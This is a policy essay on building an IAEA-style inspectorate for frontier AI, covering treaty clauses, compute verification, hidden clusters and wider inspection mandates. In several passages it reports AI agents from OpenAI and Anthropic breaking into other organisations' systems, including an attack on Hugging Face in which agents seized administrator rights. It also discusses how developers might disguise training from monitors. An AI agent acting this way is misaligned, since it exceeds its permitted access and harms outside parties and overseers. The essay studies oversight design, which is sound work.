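The procedure could work very well for a site in a third country. If the United States and China agreed, inspectors could be inside within a day, faster than the IAEA has ever gained access to an undeclared site in an unwilling state. Smaller members would accept tighter constraints than the United States and China, mainly in return for the right to own and use AI chips, which the treaty denies to non-members.

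### Who decides on a breach

Under Article XI, a member that suspects another state of a violation first notifies that state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can go to the Executive Council, which may find a violation. The Council can then require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

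Article XI sets no voting rule for finding a country in breach. Article III requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions" but doesn't define "proactive". If a finding of breach counts as proactive, the Council cannot find the United States or China in breach without that country's agreement. By contrast, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance over China's objections, and Iran over those of China and Russia.

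The treaty also leaves referral undefined. Article XI creates no duty to tell the UN, or even the other members, about a violation. The treaty's text mentions the Security Council only in Article XII, as one of several places a state may turn before it uses force. The commentary adds that the Executive Council's recommendations may go to the General Assembly and the Security Council, but neither text specifies who would send them, when, or with what evidence.

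This omission matters mainly for breaches by countries other than the two leaders, because each leader could also veto a Security Council resolution against itself. Against other violators, a resolution could make sanctions binding on countries that never joined the coalition, the ones most likely to help a violator obtain chips.

### What members may do about it

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" without waiting for a finding if it has credible evidence that a state or company is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the target does not have to belong to the coalition.

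Except in emergencies, a member must try other measures before attacking, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also identify its target and explain when it will stop in a published statement. It may not annex territory or use the treaty as an excuse to overthrow a government. In return, the other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression.

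The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards. If this review also requires consensus, an attacker with a seat on the Council can block any criticism. Article XII thus allows force to be used before any finding is made, and a finding may never follow. In the IAEA's system, a finding comes first and is then reported to the Security Council, which may authorise force.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments will protect themselves whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to write down the limits. They also hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade members to wait for a ruling. This is reasonable for a small rogue project in a country with few allies, but much harder to believe between the United States and China. A government whose data centre has just been bombed is likely to see the attack as a provocation, even if it signed a treaty agreeing not to.

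Article XV requires a departing state to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. It could still be attacked after leaving. The clause is clearly meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested nuclear weapons, though a state determined to build superintelligence would presumably ignore the clause and rely on its own defences.

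### Dangers outside the treaty's rules

The draft gives the secretariat some room to act on dangers even when no one has broken a listed rule. The secretariat can pause a training run that both governments had approved if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Under Article XIII, it also tests models trained within the limits, and its director-general may release detailed results to members or the public if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. The IAEA's director-general has no such explicit right to warn the public.

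Whistleblowers also get protection, whether they report violations or "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction".

Challenge inspectors have a narrower remit and may pass on to the Executive Council only what is "pertinent to the Agreement", a limit that protects the host's secrets. If an inspector looking for hidden chips found plans to use an existing, permitted model for a cyberattack on a hospital network, the inspector might have no right to report them at all. An employee at the site who reported the plans might have trouble claiming the treaty's protection, since the attack would not threaten extinction.

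### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check whether declared models came from the declared training and have the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable score on a weapons test. Inspectors would also rule out undeclared uses of computing power, whether in hidden data centres or on large numbers of chips scattered across many small sites.

One proposal describes six largely separate ways to gather information. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Any of the six might be enough if it worked perfectly, and using them together could compensate for failures in individual methods.

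Only the methods that depend on people are nearly ready to use. A determined state could probably get around the others until engineers build and test much better equipment. An inspectorate founded soon would therefore depend on tips and interviews, as UNSCOM did in Iraq, and would face the same suspicion of working for foreign spies.

Harack and colleagues examined several possible agreements and made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make their conclusions more robust. They note that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying.

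Ansari looked at 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but only from companies that cooperate. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Counters built into chips would be harder to fool. Ansari cites estimates that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, so widespread use is five and a half to eight years away.

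Ansari suggests that inspectors should not wait for perfect devices. The IAEA's seals can be broken, but it is hard to break one without leaving a trace. With similar equipment for AI chips, inspectors would at least know where to ask questions.

### Finding hidden data centres

An undeclared data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, so satellites and power companies' records can help to locate it. But power use does not show whether the data centre is being used to train an AI model or to simulate the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often such methods would raise a false alarm. Someone would eventually have to go inside to check, and the draft treaty lets two governments prevent that.

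Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the time in days is roughly 11,700 divided by the number of H100s. Large clusters lose some efficiency, so a violator would need longer than the shorter times below.

| Hidden H100s | How hard they are to find, on the treaty's estimates | Time to reach the ban |
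|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | The largest cluster allowed without monitoring | 2 years |

A secret centre with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit well before the five-day deadline for answering a complaint, so inspectors would have to find it before it started work. Intelligence agencies could probably do this. Small clusters are the hardest to find, but they are slow enough that a whistleblower would have months to come forward. Mid-sized clusters of around 1,000 chips are difficult to handle.

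Dozens of existing models have crossed the limit, so crossing it would not be a disaster in itself. The limit is low because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, 1,000 chips could do two years from now what takes 9,000 today. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

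Baker and colleagues take on an easier task by considering only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their fairly hopeful conclusions therefore do not extend to the small clusters that the draft treaty would also regulate.

The treaty proposal also states that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. In August 2025, it treated this limit as acceptable because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic casts doubt on whether that is still true of current models. If finished models can now do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which would mean looking at the work of ordinary customers.

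### Which IAEA tools could be reused

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, compares them with possible equivalents for AI, and discusses three in detail.

She rated a database of public information as the most feasible. In the IAEA's version, software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. An AI version could add patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build one without asking any government or company for permission.

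AI developers could expand their voluntary reporting, much as states already send the IAEA more trade data than they have to. Developers already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks. They could add incident reports, announcements that they are taking part in outside audits, and specific results from tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

Krawec rated tools by how easy they would be to introduce. She gave the lowest rating to confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre, because they require a central body with the power to demand them. These inventories are the tool closest to what IAEA inspectors do. The tools she rated as easy are easy mainly because they need no mandate.

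A public database would also achieve less. It would have recorded the attack on Hugging Face as soon as the company disclosed it in July 2026, but it could not have identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers. Public sources are useful to the IAEA in large part because it can compare them with states' declarations and its own inspection findings. A public AI database would have no confidential records to compare them with.

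### What governments have asked for

On 22 September 2026 the leaders or ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the initiative. The signatories also want UN members to consider a new international body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

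Anews reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, but it describes the second task slightly differently, as helping to "facilitate verification". The difference could be important because a body that verifies compliance reaches its own conclusions, as the IAEA does, while one that facilitates verification might only supply data and leave the conclusions to governments, as the secretariat of the nuclear test ban treaty does.

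The third task is the most original. It would let the body alert governments to a danger before there is a violation to report, since a model can cross a capability threshold without anyone breaking a rule. Most of the treaties that inspectors work under today do not go this far. But as both accounts describe it, the proposal does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, whether the meeting would be compulsory, or what the states could do once they met. It also gives inspectors no stated right to enter a company's offices or a data centre.

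The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States and China, the body would have no authority over most frontier developers. The United Kingdom's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's coming G20 presidency, so his absence may not mean that he opposes the idea.

In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a summit on AI safety in Barbados that governments should agree by next year on a framework for managing AI's risks. He wanted "independent, credible oversight" to support it, The Brussels Times reported. That phrase could describe either a panel of scientists that publishes an annual report or an inspectorate with a right of entry. He did not say who should receive the oversight body's findings.

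The United States and China have separately agreed to a dialogue on AI. Talks between two governments do not require inspectors, but all three of the researchers' designs would be weak without both countries. The dialogue may therefore affect what is possible more than the longer list of signatories does.

The UN General Assembly also has a meeting set for 15 December. The Assembly cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but it could let the Secretary-General investigate serious AI incidents, as it did in 1987 for alleged chemical and biological attacks. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto such an inquiry. The investigators would still need permission to enter the country where the developer keeps its records, which in most cases would be the United States.

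## The case for and against a broader remit over AI developers

Governments could broaden an AI inspectorate's remit by letting inspectors into more places, giving them more kinds of risk to look for, letting them open inquiries without a request, or letting them act before a political body votes. A government might accept one of these changes and refuse the others, so each needs its own argument.

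Suppose a treaty limits how much computation developers may use to train a model. An inspector visits a declared data centre and finds from the logs that the developer kept within the limit, but that its AI agents have been getting into other organisations' computers, including a hospital's. The treaty has no rule about that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did something similar in 2026, with no treaty inspector present.

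### More places

Developers write their own declarations, so one that wants to hide research will leave it out. The research may need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster that small.

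The best evidence may be in an office, because researchers keep notes on their ideas and experiments. In the hospital case, the data centre's logs could show what the agents did, but the inspector would probably need the company's internal messages to learn whether managers knew about it.

Wider access also exposes secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that records of chips, networks and workloads could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. It describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears espionage hands over less data. The other side then doubts its compliance more, domestic critics on that side demand more access, and the first government's fear grows. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that can detect a banned training run from power records can also estimate a rival's progress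 from them.

Daley cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. No technical expert had derived either number. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Software could do some of the inspectors' work. Scher suggests that AI tools screen a developer's code and records and pass on only what is relevant to compliance. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could run checks without revealing private data. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, though he concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

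In the hospital case, a filter that reports only whether the training run stayed under the limit would never show the inspector the break-in. Governments that want both secrecy and warnings about other dangers would have to decide beforehand which dangers the filter should report.

A search warrant is a less sweeping way to widen access. In one version Scher describes, an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each search. The judge could reject a request that seemed aimed at trade secrets. But a host could keep inspectors out by never agreeing on a judge, so the treaty would have to settle the appointment before the first dispute.

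More access also takes more staff. Ansari considers ordinary data centre inspections possible now but labour-intensive. The top level of one auditing scheme includes short-notice visits to catch a developer that is actively deceiving inspectors, but the scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### More kinds of risk

The inspector in the invented case has already seen the break-in, but the treaty does not cover what happened, so a right to visit more places would not help.

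An AI treaty would probably develop many such gaps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A limit on training, for example, could leave a gap because, as Daley points out, reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computation when they answer a question.

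Regulators could keep replacing old rules with better ones and never catch up. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes this cycle in AI testing. Researchers build a harder benchmark when models master the old one, and they tighten an evaluation's procedure when someone games it. Gasser et al. think treating each failure as a separate technical fault misses the wider pattern.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes the more basic criticism that AI should not be treated as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over inputs such as chips and talent. The institute offers this as a reason to doubt arms control for AI. But if counting misses much of what matters, that is also a reason to let inspectors do more than count.

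Covering more risks would require harder judgements. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI governance, an inspector must be as capable as the inspected party to carry out checks on capability, but not to carry out physical checks. Expertise is also expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

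Vague wording would add to the difficulty. "Serious danger" could mean different things in Washington and Beijing, and a developer could not tell in advance what would count. Negotiators might respond by listing only the worst cases. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, warns that such "lowest common denominator" rules might not address the situation at hand.

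Much of this objection goes away if inspectors report facts and leave the judgement to others. An inspector needs no theory of AI risk to report that an AI agent entered a hospital's computer without permission. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. He and Hinton could presumably still agree that a break-in had happened, even though they disagree about what it means.

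Even a registry may omit the next dangerous behaviour, so drafters could add a general clause covering anything that has harmed people outside the company or is about to. Like the EU's requirement of a "concrete identifiable" risk, this clause would exclude general worries about the pace of AI, but it would let the inspector report the hospital break-in.

### Inquiries without a request

Suppose that no inspector had visited the data centre. The hospital notices an intrusion, but its government decides not to complain because it relies on the developer's home country for defence. If the inspectorate has to wait for a complaint, nobody investigates.

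Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, gives an example from chemical weapons inspection. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia's army had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, but as of November that year the OPCW had not officially investigated.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This would work better for detecting hidden training than for the hospital case, because a break-in may use too little computation to stand out. To catch such a break-in, the inspectorate would also need the right to act on a tip from the hospital or a whistleblower.

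Several teams of researchers looked for evidence in past treaties during a two-day sprint in April 2026. They analysed a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the Alva Myrdal Centre maintains at Uppsala University and describes in *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, compared types of inspector. They sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two states, the states inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, they did so under 53% of mechanisms, and an international body inspected under the rest. International bodies were also much more likely to have the job of challenge inspections:

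| Who inspects | Mechanisms | For challenge inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An international body | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| The states themselves | 78 | 4 | 5% |

Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. That seems plausible, but 13 challenge mechanisms is a small sample, and several can come from a single treaty. The study also counts what treaties allow rather than what inspectors have done, so it includes powers that nobody has used, such as the OPCW's power to conduct challenge inspections. Because challenge inspections still depend on a state's accusation, the result is better evidence for having neutral inspectors than for letting them start inquiries themselves.

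*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) measures something closer to that power. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections start automatically. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The paper finds weaker verification in multilateral agreements, even for equally dangerous weapons, and attributes the best results to "political symmetry" between the parties.

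The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving access depth 2.0 and automatic triggers 1.5, though users can change them in the online tool. Symmetry also doesn't explain one of the highest scores, 48.82 for the 2015 Iran deal. Only Iran accepted inspections under that deal, in return for sanctions relief. An AI developer's home country might likewise accept inspectors who can start investigations on their own initiative in exchange for something valuable.

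Inspectors who can open their own inquiries may search for violations without specific grounds, so the inspected party needs a way to respond. A team at an AI safety hackathon coded all 128 agreements in the Uppsala database for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and compliance, and the right to challenge a finding. Authority and burden rose almost together across the agreements, while the right to challenge lagged behind both. Two-party agreements tended to combine inspections with heavy obligations, while those with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection.

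This coding shows whether a right exists, but not how states use it or who bears the burden. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by this measure, although it exempts the nuclear powers' arsenals from the inspections that other members must accept. The study also cannot show that a right of appeal makes states more likely to comply.

Most of the agreements may produce no inspectors' finding to contest. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted the same 128 agreements into four levels of oversight: verification, self-reporting, consultation and none. Nearly 40% had none. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, which Tefera and colleagues attribute to a loss of mutual trust. This decline suggests that governments have become less willing to create inspection bodies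 of any kind, though it is weak evidence of how well the older agreements worked.

An AI treaty could let the inspection body open inquiries on its own initiative, while giving the developer and its government a quick hearing. Under Euratom, a judge has three days to rule when a company refuses inspectors entry, so a right to object need not cause a long delay.

### Action before a vote

Nuclear inspectors often have some time to work. Brundage notes that the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. He thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous might take months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two days in July 2026, while the test ban treaty gives its council four days just to decide whether to send inspectors.

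Secret training raises the same difficulty. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, other governments learn about it but get no advance warning.

The usual fear is that states would refuse to join a body with such powers, and research on environmental treaties gives mixed evidence. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2017) found that specific obligations reduced participation but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased participation. But Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on that study, found elsewhere that treaties they class as "hard" deter ratification, using data on 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000. Ratification was also less likely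 where a legislature had to approve it by a supermajority, as the US Senate must.

Neither result transfers easily to AI. Environmental treaties do not usually let an official shut down a company's computers. High average participation would also be of little use if the United States and China stayed out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, including one on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. By that account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

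Tefera and colleagues suggest going ahead without the reluctant powers, as governments did with cluster munitions. Negotiators set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state could block the text. Although 111 states signed, the United States, Russia and China did not. This approach can work for a ban that states carry out at home, but it is much less useful for inspectors who need to enter offices in California or Beijing.

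Companies might also relocate or withhold their products. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) notes that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay the AI Act. It accepts that strict rules might drive firms abroad, but argues that the arms control record should make people less certain of this. It considers domestic politics the greater constraint.

Even if every country joined, a government could still ignore an order. Wasil's main doubt about an "IAEA for AI" is that the IAEA cannot intervene directly, so enforcement depends on the great powers. They may protect an ally, as Russia did with Syria, or abandon an agreement, as the United States did with the Iran deal. Emergency powers would not remove this dependence, because an AI inspectorate would still need the host government to enforce them.

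Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks computer chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But he wrote while bombs were falling on Iran, even though by his account nobody really doubted the agency's main conclusions. Reliable facts had not settled the dispute, and they were also incomplete, because inspectors could measure uranium enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon. He expects similar gaps in AI. For instance, inspectors might struggle to tell whether a company has quietly disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research. An inspector with the power to stop that research might therefore not know when to use it.

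The power to act would also draw inspectors further into politics. In Iraq, governments lobbied over the wording of reports once the conclusions affected sanctions, and a developer facing a shutdown would have a similar incentive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that scientific bodies lose authority if they don't balance political legitimacy with credible science. A treaty could reduce this risk by having inspectors establish the facts and a different official issue any order.

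### The hospital case under four mandates

The deadlines and powers in this table are invented, like the case itself.

| Mandate | Who learns of the break-in | How fast | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit only | Nobody outside the developer | Never | The inspector certifies that the developer kept within the limit |
| Duty to pass on wider concerns | The director-general, then the developer's and the hospital's governments | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Both governments can use their own laws; the inspectorate makes no finding |
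| Power to investigate wider concerns | The same people, then the political council | The council meets within 14 days | The inspectorate demands records and makes a finding; the council votes on a response |
| Emergency power as well | The same people | The director-general can act on the first day | The developer must cut its agents' outside connections for seven days; the order lapses unless the council confirms it |

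An inspector who can enforce only the training limit writes an accurate report that doesn't help the hospital. Telling the hospital directly would probably break the treaty's confidentiality rules, so a conscientious inspector would have to become a whistleblower.

Under its duty to pass on concerns, the inspectorate informs both the developer's government and the hospital's government within four days. It informs both because the developer's government may prefer to keep quiet. The hospital's government can then help the hospital secure its systems and warn others, though the inspectorate does not tell it whether the developer was at fault.

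A body with the power to investigate could answer that question, but two weeks is a long time if the agents are still active. Of these measures, only the emergency order could stop them on the first day, and only if the developer complies or its government makes it comply.

Referral to the UN Security Council would probably add little. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that the Council's focus on peace and security prevented a fuller discussion of AI's dangers at its September 2026 meeting. A break-in at one hospital might not fall within that focus. If the developer were American, the United States could also veto any binding measure.

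### Designs in between

A duty to report wider concerns, without power to judge them, would require the least of governments. Stanciuc reported that the 21 countries that called for an international body in September 2026 also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a proposal by Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, that developers confidentially notify a regulator of serious cyber capabilities before any offence or reportable incident occurs. Miars and colleagues think reporting rules would be easier to adopt for AI than deep access to systems and training data.

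Inspectors might report too much for fear of withholding a warning that turns out to matter, and developers would then show them as little as possible. Requiring reports only when the inspector has evidence of actual or imminent harm to outsiders should keep the number down. The recipient should also have to record what it did with each report, because governments could otherwise ignore the warnings.

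A modest reporting duty could grow into a broader remit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a case study for AI, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with authorities and precedents that let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. After a few years of reports on break-ins, governments would know which ones needed a proper investigation. But they might treat the reporting system as sufficient and never expand it.

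An automatic referral deadline would limit delays after inspectors find a problem. The director-general would send the case to the political council after, say, 30 days, whether or not anyone had voted to hear it. This rule would have prevented the IAEA's Board from holding back its report on Iran for fifteen months. Diplomats would lose some room to bargain, and a few weak cases would reach the council before anyone had finished checking them. A developer could also stall until the deadline, so missing records should count against it, as they do in aviation audits.

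A deadline makes sure the council receives the case, but the council may still do nothing. Researchers on verification often leave open how to respond to violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and proposes sending serious or repeated violations to an enforcement body, which could lead to export controls and loss of access to shared computing power. It acknowledges that states would have to impose these measures themselves.

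Daley recommends agreeing beforehand on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended market access. Goldschmidt's generic resolution for nuclear cases works similarly. The agreement could also set a deadline for the council to decide, after which the mildest consequence would take effect automatically. Developers and their governments would then have a reason to want a decision.

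Emergency powers that lapse unless the council confirms them are the most ambitious of the three designs. The official can act on weak evidence only if the order is short, because a longer order costs the developer more. Suppose an order costs $10 million a day and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the danger is real. The order is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents is greater than its total cost, so a seven-day order needs a probability of danger above 7%, while a thirty-day order needs one above 30%.

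The formula leaves out the damage that false alarms do to trust. A rival government might give the inspectorate a dubious tip to delay a competitor by a week. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down, and American critics would probably make the same argument about any order against an American company. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. A treaty could forbid a second order based on the same facts and let the developer challenge the first one before a judge within a few days.

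It also matters what happens to an order if the council doesn't vote. The developer's allies can end the order by stalling if it lapses without a vote, while the accuser's allies can prolong it by stalling if it continues until the council cancels it. Governments would probably accept an order that lapses more readily, because a mistaken one would at least end by itself.

The evidence required for an emergency order could also depend on how much of a burden the order imposes. Cutting a developer's agents off from outside networks might stop legitimate work, so it should require real evidence of danger. An order to preserve records imposes so little burden that it needs hardly any evidence. Such an order would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the system holding their message board before the company had copied the board.
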